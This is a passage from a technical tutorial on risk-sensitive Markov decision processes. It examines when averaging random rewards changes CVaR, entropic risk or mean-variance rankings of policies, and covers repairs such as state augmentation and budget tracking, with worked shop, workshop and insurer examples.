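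They prove a similar result for a changed discount factor, but there the difficulty comes from shaping, whose bonus contains γ. The averages r′ don't involve γ, so they remain correct under a new discount factor.

Each of the three kinds of average in the taxi example stays correct as long as the probabilities used to compute it don't change. If passengers' choices of destination change, the average tip for each destination is still correct, but the average fare over all destinations is not. An average over the driver's actions becomes incorrect when the policy changes. The driver who tossed a coin to choose between passengers, worth 22, and parcels, worth 18, had a single reward of 20. If that reward is used to compare other policies, always taking passengers and always taking parcels both score 20. Comparing policies therefore requires a separate average for each action, even when the only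 objective is the mean.

### Only the mean is safe in every problem

For any other kind of objective, there is some problem in which averaging the rewards leads to the wrong choice of policy. Kastner and colleagues prove this in a study of learned models. A learned model is a program's own estimate of the rewards and transition probabilities, which it uses for planning. Grimm and colleagues had earlier called a model "proper value equivalent" if every policy has the same expected return, from every state, in the model as in reality. Such a model is good enough to find the policy with the highest expected return, even if it is wrong about much else. One such model combines the true transition probabilities with the simplified reward.

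Proposition 3.1 in their paper concerns risk measures for which, in every MDP, a policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the MDP itself. They conclude that such a measure must be an increasing function of the mean.

The proof needs only one state. Suppose a measure ρ gives different values to two distributions with the same mean, say ρ(ν₁) < ρ(ν₂). Let the reward for action a be drawn from ν₁ and the reward for action b from ν₂, and set γ = 0 so that only one reward counts. In the model, each action gives its mean reward for certain, so every policy has the correct expected return. Since the means are equal, the two actions tie and a is optimal in the model. With the original random rewards, however, a is worse than b under ρ. This contradicts the assumption about ρ, so ρ can depend only on the mean.

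The model in this proof is the one that reward simplification produces, so the result applies to simplification as well as to more unusual learned models. The word "increasing" requires the further assumption that a larger guaranteed sum scores higher than a smaller one. Without it, a measure that favours the lowest mean would also rank policies identically in the model and in reality.

The argument so far relies on a tie in the model, so a user might still pick b by luck, just as the shop owner in the two-period problem could order correctly by luck. A small bonus for the worse action breaks the tie. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 or −1 on a fair coin flip, action b always gives 0, and the risk measure is CVaR at level ½. Then a has a CVaR of −1 and b has a CVaR of 0. Adding 0.01 to both outcomes of a raises its true CVaR to −0.99, still far worse than 0, but its simplified reward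 becomes 0.01, so a is now the only optimal action in the model. The same method works for any measure that rises by c when the return rises by a constant c, as VaR, CVaR, spectral measures and entropic risk all do. Any positive bonus smaller than the gap between ρ(ν₁) and ρ(ν₂) will do. The probability of reaching a target doesn't have this property, but the shop example with a target of 2 already showed a clear mistake without a tie.

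#### How large the loss can be

Proposition 3.2 quantifies the loss for spectral measures, using the earlier one-state example with γ = ½. Always choosing action a gives a return of 0, while always choosing action b gives a return uniform between −2 and 2. The two actions tie in the simplified model, so always choosing b is one of its optimal policies. The true CVaR of that policy at level α is −2(1 − α), which is worse than always choosing a by 1.5 at α = 0.25 and by 1.9 at α = 0.05.

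For a general spectral measure, suppose that the weight φ is at most δ on the best fraction ε of outcomes, and that no reward is larger than R_max in either direction. The example then gives a loss of at least

ε(1 − δ) R_max/(1 − γ)

This is because the weights most favourable to b put δ on each of the best outcomes and spread the rest evenly over the others, which gives b a value of exactly minus this amount. For CVaR, ε is 1 − α and δ is 0. The published version has 1 − δ(1 − ε) in place of 1 − δ. That can't be right when δ is 1, because the plain mean then qualifies and loses nothing, but the published formula gives a positive loss.

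The result shows only that some problem has a loss this large, and the example uses γ = ½. For CVaR at level ½ with γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the CVaR error bound from the previous section limits the loss from averaging to about 14, whereas the formula would wrongly give 50. The limit is lower because luck at different steps partly cancels over a long run.

### The same noise under every policy

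A proposition about every possible MDP says little about a particular one. One favourable case is noise that no decision can affect. Suppose that the reward noise has the same distribution after every state and action, that it is independent of the next state, that the number of steps is fixed or infinite, and that policies look only at the state and the step number. For every policy, the true return is then

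G = G′ + N

where N is independent of G′ and has the same distribution whichever policy the decision maker follows.

Variances of independent quantities add up, so Var(G) = Var(G′) + Var(N). An objective of the form E[G] − λVar(G) falls by the same λVar(N) for every policy, and the order stays the same. Entropic risk also adds up:

(1/β) ln E[exp(βG)] = (1/β) ln E[exp(βG′)] + (1/β) ln E[exp(βN)]

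The last term is again the same for all policies. This remains true with discounting, because N is then the discounted sum of the noise.

CVaR is not additive in this way. Suppose the first reward is 20 or −20 with equal probability, whatever the decision maker does. Action A then leads to a state with a reward of 0. Action B leads with equal probability to a state with a reward of 10 or one with a reward of −1. There is no discounting. Averaging replaces the first reward with 0 and leaves the later ones unchanged.

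| Measure | A, simplified | B, simplified | A, true | B, true | Better action in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = ½ | 0 | −1 | −20 | −15.5 | B |
| VaR, α = ½ | 0 | −1 | −20 | −10 | B |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0 | −1 | −20 | −16.2 | B |
| Mean − 0.2 × variance | 0 | −1.55 | −80 | −81.55 | A |
| Entropic risk, β = −1 | 0 | −0.31 | −19.31 | −19.61 | A |
| Worst return | 0 | −1 | −20 | −21 | A |

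All six measures rank A above B under the simplified rewards, but three of them rank B above A under the true rewards. With the noise included, B's possible totals are 30, 19, −10 and −21, and the worst half consists of −10 and −21. The chance of winning 10 improves one of these two outcomes, so it counts towards CVaR, whereas without the noise it affected only the best half.

Adding the same variance to both actions preserves the gap between their variances but not the gap between their standard deviations. For example, adding a variance of 400 to each leaves the variance gap at 30.25 but shrinks the standard deviation gap from 5.5 to about 0.7.

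In this example, averaging makes the CVaR of both actions look far too favourable, yet it leads to a choice that is too cautious. The direction of the error in the CVaR values therefore doesn't determine whether the choice is too risky or too cautious.

#### Which measures pass this test

Economists have worked out which measures keep gambles in the same order under all noise of this kind, which they call background risk. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) study measures of bounded gambles that never fall when the outcome improves. They prove that such a measure gives a sum of independent gambles the sum of their values only if it is a weighted average of entropic risks with different values of β, with the mean, the worst outcome and the best outcome as limiting cases. A preference that ignores independent background risk must have a certainty equivalent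 of this form. VaR and CVaR don't have this form, except at their extreme levels. Mu and colleagues note that the median, which is VaR at level ½, keeps gambles in the same order when a constant is added to all of them, but not necessarily when noise is added.

Averaging removes only noise with mean zero, which makes the test slightly easier. For this case they show that, under some conditions on continuity and risk aversion, the measure can also include any non-decreasing function of the mean. For example, a decision maker could add the cube of the mean to an entropic risk and still keep the order.

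The first list omits mean-variance objectives because they sometimes give an improvement a lower score. With λ = 1, an even chance of 0 or 10 scores 5 − 25 = −20, while a guaranteed 0 scores 0, even though the gamble never returns less. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) replaces the requirement about improvements with a weaker one, that a mean-preserving spread must never score higher. Under this requirement, mean minus a multiple of the variance is the only certainty equivalent that is additive over independent gambles.

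Heavy-tailed noise further narrows the choice of risk measure. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if the gambles may have any distribution with finite moments, the mean is the only measure that both respects improvements and adds up. *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (2019) extends this result to larger classes of distributions with a finite mean. Entropic risk is excluded because it can be minus infinity. If the noise shared by all policies has a heavy enough lower tail, every policy has an entropic risk of minus infinity, so the measure can no longer rank them.

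#### When noise makes everyone follow the mean

Common noise can change the order of two returns under many measures at once. One return first-order dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every target. Every measure that depends only on the distribution, and never ranks a return lower when its outcomes improve, then ranks the dominant return at least as high. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if X has a higher mean than Y, some independent noise Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. For any finite list of returns with different means, a single noise can make each return dominate all those with lower means.

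The proof uses the fact that X has the higher mean, so the curve P(Y ≤ t) lies above P(X ≤ t) on average. Adding noise replaces each curve with a moving average of itself, and if the noise is spread out enough, the curves no longer cross. The proof is hardest in the far tails, where a normal distribution thins out too fast to remove the crossings.

A small example in the 2021 paper by Mu and colleagues shows the effect. X is 1 with probability ⅓ and 0 otherwise, and Y is uniform between −0.6 and 0.4. At level 0.65, the VaR of X is 0 and the VaR of Y is 0.05, so Y looks better. When a fair coin flip adds 0.2 or −0.2 to each, X dominates Y, and the VaRs become 0.2 for X and 0.05 for Y. If X and Y are the simplified returns of two policies and the coin flip is reward noise, averaging removes the noise that makes X the better choice for everyone.

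How much noise this takes depends on its tails. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) considers an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. If the background noise has a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, a standard deviation of $156 is enough to make accepting the gamble the dominant choice. For a gamble between winning $110 and losing $100, a standard deviation of $1,557 is enough. By the paper's condition, a gamble with a positive mean is worth accepting under every such measure if its entropic risk at β = −1/S is at least 0, where S measures how slowly the lower tail of the noise thins out.

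Pomatto and colleagues show that when two gambles have equal means, adding suitable noise to both makes the one with the lower variance better for every risk-averse expected-utility maximizer. Guan, Zou and Hu (2026), in *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance*, extend these results to weaker forms of dominance, where the ranking depends on higher moments.

Most models of repeated choice have bounded rewards, which limits what these theorems imply for them. Bounded noise can't make B dominate A in the table above, because B's worst return will always be 1 lower than A's. Such noise can still reverse the order under CVaR, as the ±20 coin did.

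#### How restrictive the condition is

Identical noise is a strong assumption. In the workshop, takings are uncertain at full speed but not at half speed, so the noise depends on the decision. Even when every step has the same noise, policies can differ in how many steps they take. Suppose each step adds independent noise with variance 1, and the objective is the mean minus half the variance. A three-step route has a fixed simplified return of 5, and a ten-step route has 7. The ten-step route has the higher simplified return, but the three-step route scores higher on the objective, with 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 against 7 − 5 = 2.

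For mean-variance objectives, a weaker condition is enough. Averaging preserves the order of two policies if it removes the same amount of variance from both, even if their rewards are linked to the next state. The recursion for lost variance gives that amount for any fixed policy.

### Gaps larger than the error

A large enough gap between two policies settles their order whatever the noise looks like. Suppose averaging changes the risk figure of any policy by at most e, and policy A beats policy B by more than 2e in the simplified model. Then

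ρ(G_A) ≥ ρ(G′_A) − e > ρ(G′_B) + e ≥ ρ(G_B)

so A is also better in reality. It follows that the policy that looks best in the simplified model can never be more than 2e below the true best.

If the noise is unrelated to the next state and the policies depend only on the state, the simplified figure for CVaR, spectral measures and risk-averse entropic risk is never less favourable than the true one. B's true figure is then no higher than its simplified one, so a gap larger than e is enough to rank A and B correctly. If A has no reward noise, its simplified figure is exact and any gap is enough.

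For CVaR, the error bound from the previous section can serve as e. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 at each step, e is about 0.56 at α = 0.25 and about 1.4 at α = 0.05. Returns then range from 0 to 20, and a gap of 1.2 between two policies is enough to guarantee their order at α = 0.25 for any kind of noise. At α = 0.05 the gap would have to exceed 2.8, or 1.4 if the noise is unrelated to the next state.

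The test is often inconclusive because the bound is based on the worst case. In the two-period shop, the policy with the best average beat never ordering by only 0.5 in the simplified model, while the bound on the CVaR error was 19.4. The test therefore could not confirm this ranking, which was in fact the reverse of the true one.

### Weak risk aversion

A decision maker who is only slightly risk-averse will usually follow the mean, and averaging preserves the mean. For entropic risk this can be made exact. If all returns lie within a range of width D, Hoeffding's lemma gives, for negative β,

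E[G] − |β|D²/8 ≤ (1/β) ln E[exp(βG)] ≤ E[G]

The same inequalities hold for G′, so if policy A's mean return exceeds policy B's by more than |β|D²/8, A is better under both the true and the simplified rewards.

In the workshop, a single day's takings lie between −10 and 10, so D²/8 is 50. Full speed has a mean of 6 and half speed 4. The inequality therefore guarantees that full speed is better as long as |β| is below 0.04. The exact switch to half speed is at |β| of about 0.052, so the guarantee is fairly tight here. At β = −0.1, the value used earlier, full speed is worth only about 1.8, and averaging leads to the wrong choice.

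The condition gets stricter as the range of returns widens. With returns between 0 and 20, D²/8 is again 50, so a difference of 1 in the mean guarantees the correct ranking only if |β| is below 0.02. CVaR is below the mean by at most (1 − α)D, so with the same range and difference in means, α must be above 0.95, which allows only slight risk aversion.

The means must be strictly different. A fair bet of 1 or −1 and a certain 0 have the same mean, so the simplified rewards make them tie, but even slight risk aversion favours the certain 0. When a problem has infinitely many policies, for example because policies can randomize, many of them will have means closer together than any fixed gap. The simplified rewards can then rank these policies incorrectly, but the loss is limited, because the entropic risk of the policy with the highest mean is at most |β|D²/8 below the best entropic risk.

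### Choosing too cautiously

Averaging can also hide that two rewards cancel. In the two-step example with opposed rewards, the true return is always 0, but the simplified return is 1 or −1. Suppose the alternative is a certain return of −0.1. At level α = 0.25, the simplified CVaR of the opposed rewards is −1, so a decision maker who relies on it will choose the certain loss of 0.1 over a certain 0. They would make the same mistake with any certain loss smaller than 1. Entropic risk with β = −1 also leads them to choose the loss of 0.1, since its simplified value is −0.43.

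Hedging has this structure. A farmer agrees in spring to a contract that pays out if the crop price falls and costs money if it rises. The settlement depends on the new price, which is part of the next state, and the income from selling the crop comes later. Replacing the settlement with its average of zero leaves the later income still varying with the price, so the hedged farm looks exactly as risky as an unhedged one. A cautious farmer might then buy insurance against a risk the contract already covers.

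### A checklist before averaging

1. Check whether any reward is still uncertain once the state and action are known. If none is, averaging changes nothing.
2. If the objective and all its limits use only expected values, use the averages. Keep them separate for each action, and recompute them whenever the transition probabilities change.
3. If the noise is independent of the next state and identical under every policy, averaging is safe for mean-variance objectives, entropic risk and the worst return. Check that policies don't react to past rewards or change the number of steps. Don't extend this to CVaR, VaR or the standard deviation.
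4. For other measures, find a limit e on the error. Trust the order of two policies if their simplified figures differ by more than 2e, or by more than e when the noise is unrelated to the next state and the measure is CVaR, a spectral measure or risk-averse entropic risk.
5. With entropic risk, compare the difference in means with |β|D²/8. If the difference is larger, choose the policy with the higher mean.
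6. If none of these conditions holds, go back to the original rewards. Recalculating the risk of a few policies that looked good under averaging is not enough, because the best policy may not be among them.

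## Methods that keep the distribution

When averaging the rewards would change the result, the calculation has to use the original rewards. Some methods can use them directly. For methods that require a fixed reward r(s,a), the user first has to change the state or the transition probabilities so that fixed rewards give the same return distribution as the original ones.

### Attaching each reward to a new state

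Ma and Yu's state-augmentation transformation turns an MDP with random or transition-based rewards into one with fixed rewards and the same return distribution.

1. For every state s, action a, next state s′ and possible reward j, create a new state (s,a,s′,j). Being in it means that the process has just moved from s to s′ under action a and produced reward j.
2. Attach j to this state as its fixed reward.
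3. Let action a′ lead from (s,a,s′,j) to (s′,a′,s″,j′) with probability p(s″|s′,a′) × P(R = j′ | s′,a′,s″).
4. Add a start state with reward 0 for each original state, because nothing has happened yet when a run begins.
5. Divide every attached reward by γ. Each reward now arrives one step late, so discounting shrinks it by an extra factor of γ, and the division cancels this.
6. Carry the policy over. In (s,a,s′,j), choose actions as the original policy does in s′.

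The proof compares the two models path by path. The original path s₀, a₀, j₀, s₁, a₁, j₁, s₂ corresponds to the new path "start in s₀", (s₀,a₀,s₁,j₀), (s₁,a₁,s₂,j₁). In both models, each step multiplies the path's probability by the same three factors: the probability of the action, of the next state, and of the reward given that transition. By induction, matching paths therefore have equal probability. They also contain the same rewards in the same order, so the return has the same distribution in both models.

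In the workshop with γ = ½, the full-speed policy produces three new states besides the start: "working, just earned 10", "broken, just lost 10" and "working, just paid 5". Their attached rewards are 20, −20 and −10, and their values are 30, −20 and 0. From a working start, the next state's value is 30 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, which has a variance of 400. Sobel's formula for fixed rewards multiplies this by γ² to get 100 for the first day. Adding the later days gives 127.0, which is the true variance, whereas the same formula gave 5.1 with averaged takings.

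The transformation also preserves nested risk, as Ma and Yu point out, because it keeps the whole sequence of rewards. The nested value of a new state is j/γ + V(s′). Multiplying by γ gives j + γV(s′), so the risk measure still acts on the reward and the later value together.

If the policy is already fixed, a simpler version is enough. The program draws the first transition at the start and treats transitions as states, so it needs no start states or delay. The full version needs both because the first transition depends on an action that has not been chosen yet.

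### Merging states

The new model can have up to |S|²|A||J| + |S| states, where |J| is the number of possible rewards. The two-period shop has three stock levels, three order sizes and seven possible rewards, so the limit is 9 × 3 × 7 + 3 = 192 states. Most of these combinations can't occur. The shop's reward table has only 14 possible transitions, so the new model has 17 states, including the three start states.

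Ma and Yu later reduced the number further. They call two states "isotopic" if they have the same reward and the same transition probabilities, and they prove that merging such states leaves the reward sequence unchanged. In the transformed model, the transition probabilities depend only on s′. States that share s′ and j are therefore isotopic, and the model only needs to keep the pair (s′,j). The shop then needs 12 states. It no longer needs separate start states, since each behaves like a state with the same stock and a last reward of 0.

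A reward with a continuous distribution would need infinitely many states. Rounding the rewards to a grid with spacing h avoids this and changes the return by at most h/(2(1−γ)) on any run, which is 0.1 when γ = 0.95 and h = 0.01.

Ma and Yu mention another drawback, which is that the transformed process loses recurrence. A recurrent process keeps returning to every state, and some methods require this. The property is lost partly because no run ever returns to the start states.

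### Who needs the transformation

The general variance recursion and distributional learning from observed transitions both work directly with random and transition-based rewards, so for them the transformation adds states without any benefit. It is useful when a theorem or program requires fixed rewards and the user can't change that requirement.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* allows random rewards but combines them with the later return by convolution, which assumes the two are independent. That is correct for scratch cards, but for the shop's takings it gives the inflated variance of 62.73 found earlier. Including the takings in the state removes the problem.

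Ma and Yu also present the transformation as a platform for risk-sensitive Q-learning. This is true only in the sense that it corrects the input to a risk calculation, and the user still has to supply a method that maximizes a risk measure. Q-learning on the new states still estimates average returns, so in the workshop it would still choose full speed.

### Tracking the reward so far

For static CVaR, the best action can depend on everything earned up to now, so remembering the last reward isn't enough. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that one extra number is sufficient. Write x⁻ for max(−x, 0), the amount by which x falls below zero. With z = −b, the CVaR formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev becomes

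CVaR_α(G) = max over z of { −z − (1/α) E[(G + z)⁻] }

For a fixed z, the best policy is the one with the smallest average shortfall E[(G + z)⁻]. Since G = R + γG₁, where G₁ is the return from the next step onwards,

G + z = γ(G₁ + z′), with z′ = (R + z)/γ

After one step, the problem therefore has the same form, with z′ in place of z. A program can treat (s,z) as the state, find the best action for every pair, and then search for the best starting z. The number z is often called the budget.

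*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this method. The augmented problem gives a reward of 0 at every step and counts the shortfall only at the end, so a learning program gets little guidance before then. The update rule also multiplies the old estimate by γ and adds nothing, so the estimates converge to 0 from any bounded starting guess, such as 0 everywhere, and can't be used to compare policies. The method works only from starting guesses in a restricted class of unbounded functions.

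Their solution is to add the constant z⁻ to the objective. This doesn't change which policy is best for a given z, and it lets the objective split into steps:

z⁻ − (G + z)⁻ = [z⁻ − (R + z)⁻] + γ[z′⁻ − (G₁ + z′)⁻]

The first bracket is a reward that the program can give immediately, and the second is the same objective one step later. When the benchmark b = −z is positive, the left side equals the smaller of G and b, so each run counts at its actual return, capped at b.

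The new reward is a shaping bonus with potential −z⁻. Ordinary shaping bonuses add up to a constant because their potential is bounded. Here the budget grows about as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the sum keeps a final term, which is the shortfall.

The table shows three runs of the two-period shop under the policy with the best average. The benchmark is 1, so the budget starts at −1.

| Demand | Takings | Budget | Rewards, 2011 method | Rewards, 2026 method |
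|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | −8, 2 | −1, −9, −7 | 0, −7 | −8, 2 |
| 1, then 1 | 0, 8 | −1, −1, 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2, then 2 | 8, 8 | −1, 7, 15 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The takings in the second period include the value of leftover stock. The rewards in the last column add up to −6, 1 and 1. The average of these sums across all nine runs is 9/16, and the CVaR at level 1/8 is 8 × 9/16 + 1 − 8 = −2.5, which matches the direct calculation.

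#### Where averaging is still safe

The budget, like the running total for a target, must use the actual reward. With averaged takings, the budget in the first run would stay at −1 and then go to 9. The run that loses 6 would count at the cap of 1, as if it had gone well, and the owner would again get the simplified CVaR of 0.5.

The formula for the new reward must also use the actual reward. For example, on a single day at full speed in the workshop with a benchmark of 6, the capped result is 6 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, so its average is 2.8. Averaging the takings before applying the cap gives 6 instead.

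After that, a program can safely replace z⁻ − (R + z)⁻ with its average given s, z and a, because the augmented problem is an ordinary one of maximizing an expected sum. The program must still draw the next state and budget together, since both depend on the same transition.

Muni and colleagues write their equations for a fixed reward r(s,a). Their planning algorithm looks up that reward in a table, so a user with random rewards has to rewrite the algorithm to average over rewards and next states jointly. Their Q-learning algorithm updates the budget with the observed reward and needs no change. The convergence theorem covers only fixed rewards, but the usual proofs for Q-learning allow bounded random rewards, so the theorem probably extends to them. One observed transition can update the estimates for every budget, because the next budget z′ can be computed from the current budget z and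 the observed reward, so one round of learning is enough for all levels α.

#### The cost of the budget

The budget is a continuous number, so a table needs a grid. Muni and colleagues prove that rounding the budget down gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding it up gives an upper bound. This assumes rewards of at most 0, which a user can arrange by subtracting a constant. With grid spacing Δ, each bound is within

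(1/α) × γΔ/(1−γ)

of the correct value. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0, γ is 0.95 and α is 0.05. Returns then span 20, and an error of at most 1% of that range requires a spacing of about 0.0005. The grid has to run from −20 to 20, so each original state needs about 76,000 entries. This is a worst-case figure, and a coarser grid will often do. The paper tests only tables, although it suggests neural networks for handling the budget without a grid.

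#### Other objectives

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use the same extra number for a wider range of objectives. They call it the stock and credit David Kreps with outlining a similar quantity for undiscounted problems in 1977. Their rewards can be random from the start, and each arrives jointly with the next state. Writing Cₜ for the stock and Gₜ for the return from step t onwards, they have

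Cₜ + Gₜ = γ⁻ᵗ (C₀ + G₀)

A program that controls the left side at step t also controls the whole return if multiplying every outcome by γ⁻ᵗ doesn't change which option is better. The average shortfall meets this condition, since doubling all outcomes doubles all shortfalls. The method also covers rewards with several components, such as when an agent must keep several quantities near their targets.

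Exponential utility doesn't meet the condition when rewards are discounted, and neither do most of the functions needed for spectral risk measures. Moghimi and Ku therefore store two numbers for spectral measures, the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor γᵗ. Their algorithm alternates between finding a good policy for a fixed utility function and updating that function from the quantiles of the resulting return. They prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the best possible value.

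Bäuerle and colleagues give the most general method. Its state is the entire joint distribution of the original state and the reward so far, and an action is a complete decision rule for all combinations of the two. The finite-horizon version can handle almost any objective that depends on the final distribution, subject to a mild continuity condition. However, it requires planning over distributions, with as many dimensions as there are pairs of a state and a possible total reward. The update formula also assumes a fixed reward r(x,a), so someone with random rewards would have to either transform the model first or put the joint probability of reward and next state into the formula.

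### Replacement rewards for entropic risk

Entropic risk without discounting allows a cheaper repair. If the reward noise is independent of the next state, we can replace the random reward with its certainty equivalent

r_β(s,a) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR) | s,a]

This is the averaged reward plus the term K/β from the earlier section. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* uses it in place of the average reward in the recursion, which then gives the exact entropic risk without changing the number of states.

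For the insurer who earns 10 or loses 90, the average reward is 0. With β = −0.01, the certainty equivalent is about −5.9. Ten independent years without discounting have an entropic risk of about −59, ten times the certainty equivalent that replaces each year's reward.

The method requires E[exp(βR)], which is harder to estimate than the average reward when losses are rare. There is a 12% chance that 20 years of records contain no claims, in which case the estimated certainty equivalent would be 10.

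#### Discounting

With discounting, the risk parameter at step t is βγᵗ, so the replacement reward changes over time. At γ = 0.95, the insurer's replacement reward is −5.9 in the first year and about −2.5 after 14 years, and it later approaches 0. The best policy can also change over time, as in the earlier lottery example. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* credits Stratton Jaquette with proving in 1976 that, with finitely many states, the best plan uses a single rule from some step onward. A program therefore needs separate tables only for the steps before that.

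Nested entropic risk uses the same β at every step, so each state and action needs only one replacement reward. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* notes that a stationary policy is optimal. The paper assumes fixed rewards between 0 and 1. If a random reward lies in that range and its noise is independent of the next state, a user can replace it with its certainty equivalent, which lies in the same range, and plan in the paper's setting.

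#### Rewards linked to the next state

If the reward is linked to the next state, the certainty equivalent alone is not enough. We can, however, rearrange Howard and Matheson's recursion into a model with fixed rewards by also changing the transition probabilities:

p_β(s′|s,a) = p(s′|s,a) × E[exp(βR) | s,a,s′] / E[exp(βR) | s,a]

These new probabilities add up to 1. Without discounting, they give

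V(s) = r_β(s,a) + (1/β) ln Σₛ′ p_β(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′))

for the chosen action a. This is the ordinary recursion for fixed rewards, and it gives the correct entropic risk. For a risk-averse decision maker, transitions with low rewards become more likely in the new model. In the workshop with β = −0.1, the probability of a breakdown at full speed rises from 0.2 to about 0.65.

Suppose the workshop starts with a working machine and runs for two days, and rewards are not discounted. The owner runs the machine at full speed when it works and repairs it when it is broken.

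| Rewards | Transition probabilities | Entropic risk, β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual takings | Original | −1.3 |
| Certainty equivalents | Reweighted | −1.3 |
| Certainty equivalents | Original | 1.8 |
| Averaged takings | Original | 8.6 |

Two days at half speed are worth exactly 8. Averaging the takings makes full speed look better, but its correct value is far below 8. Certainty equivalents with the original probabilities lead to the right choice here, but they don't account for a ruined batch and a repair bill occurring together.

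The reweighted model is correct only for entropic risk at the chosen β. Its average return and CVaR do not describe the real workshop, and a different β requires a new model. With discounting, the probabilities also change at every step.

### Could another fixed reward work for the mean?

With the entropic repair, the program still has to calculate an entropic risk. It would be more convenient to find a new reward r₂(s,a) whose average return ranks policies in the same order as the risk measure, because any standard program could then maximize that average.

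Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that this approach fails for the usual risk-averse utilities. If γ is at least 0.5 and two fixed reward functions rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order by return, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So, apart from trivial cases, no fixed reward can have a return equal to the exponential, logarithmic, power or quadratic utility of the original return.

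A small example shows the difficulty for the exponential utility −exp(−G). It has one state, γ = ½, and two actions that pay 0 and 1. If every later reward is 0, choosing 1 instead of 0 at the first step raises the utility from −1 to −0.37, a gain of 0.63. If every later reward is 1, the same change raises it from −0.37 to −0.14, a gain of 0.23. If the utility were a sum of fixed rewards, the gain would be the same in both cases.

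Skalse and Abate require a reward that ranks all policies correctly. It is easy to write a reward that only makes the best policy optimal, if that policy is deterministic and based on the state. The reward is 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for every other action. But the user has to know the policy before writing down the reward.

The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that the transition probabilities rule out. Skalse and Abate note an exception when the process is a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way. The state then contains the whole history, and a suitable reward can produce any function of the return. They object that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward stops working in a different environment.

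Budget augmentation uses the same loophole with less overhead. The state (s,z) contains the only fact about the history that matters for the shortfall, and the program updates z from observed rewards without a model of the environment. A reward defined on (s,z) can therefore account for the shortfall, which no reward defined on s alone can do.

### Which figures a program can compute recursively

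Instead of changing the model, a user might store a few more statistics for each state, such as the variance or the median of the return. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* calls a set of statistics Bellman closed if a program can update them using only the same statistics at the next states. The first K moments are Bellman closed, as we saw earlier.

The median return from a state can't be computed from the medians at the next states alone. Suppose there is no immediate reward or discounting, and the next state is X or Y with equal probability. The return from Y is always 10. If the return from X is always 0, the overall median is 0. If the return from X is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, its median is still 0, but the overall median is 10.

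*Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that no finite set of additional statistics makes quantiles closed, and shows that the maximum and minimum are closed. The program computes the worst return as the lowest value of r + γ × (worst return from s′) over all possible pairs of reward and next state.

Moments are the only closed family of expected utilities when rewards are discounted. Exponentials, and products of powers and exponentials, also qualify without discounting, but discounting excludes them because calculating the expected utility for an exponential with parameter β requires the one for βγ at the next state, then βγ² at the state after that, and so on without end.

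Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for a fixed number of steps without discounting, only the mean and entropic risk can be optimized exactly by working backwards on the original states. This holds even if the method stores the full distribution of the return. The distribution gives the correct CVaR of any given policy, but finding the best policy for CVaR still requires adding something like a budget to the state.

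For evaluation, a program can approximate the distribution with K quantiles per state. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* bounds the average error of these quantiles by

2R_max(5 − 2γ)/((1−γ)²K)

for rewards between −R_max and R_max. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, this is 2,480/K, on returns that can range from −20 to 20. A guaranteed average error of 1 therefore takes about 2,500 quantiles for each state and action. More quantiles always tighten the bound.

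A careless distributional method can still lose the spread. The same paper describes two methods for learning expectiles, which are to the mean what quantiles are to the median. The first treats the stored expectiles as possible returns, so its estimated variance collapses towards zero over repeated updates, even though it receives the original random rewards. The corrected method builds a distribution that has the stored expectiles, then updates from that distribution.

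### Learned models that match distributions

Kastner and colleagues showed that matching average returns isn't enough when a program plans with a learned model and must account for risk, so they propose matching return distributions instead. A model is "proper distribution equivalent" if every policy has the same return distribution in the model as in reality. Any measure that depends only on the return distribution then gives each policy the same score in both, so a policy that is best in the model is also best in reality.

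Such a model can be simpler than the real process, since it may ignore details that never affect the return. However, a distribution has infinitely many dimensions, and Kastner and colleagues consider this kind of model intractable to learn in practice. They instead match a chosen list of statistics for every policy, and prove that planning is then correct for any risk measure that is a linear combination of those statistics. Their argument also works for nonlinear functions of the statistics, so matching the first two moments is enough to plan correctly for the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

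Matching the first two moments isn't enough to determine CVaR. The earlier examples of a rare loss of 9 and a rare gain of 9 have the same first two moments but different CVaRs. The user therefore has to choose the risk measure before training the model, or match enough statistics to approximate the whole distribution.

The definition of equivalence also covers only policies that depend only on the current state. In Xu and Mannor's two-step example, the decision maker sees the first reward before choosing whether to gamble. Delivering the first reward after the second decision leaves the distribution of the total unchanged for every such policy. But the decision maker can no longer react to the first reward, so the best chance of reaching the target falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If the policy uses a budget, the model must match the timing of the rewards as well as their total.

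## Simulations and experiments with learning agents

The proofs establish that averaging the rewards can change the values of risk measures and the choice of policy, and in some cases they bound the resulting error. Simulations measure the error in particular problems, including ones where the return has no simple distribution. Most of the early simulations compare risk measures under a fixed policy, so they give less information about how much performance a decision maker loses by using averaged rewards to choose a policy.

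### A shop that never closes

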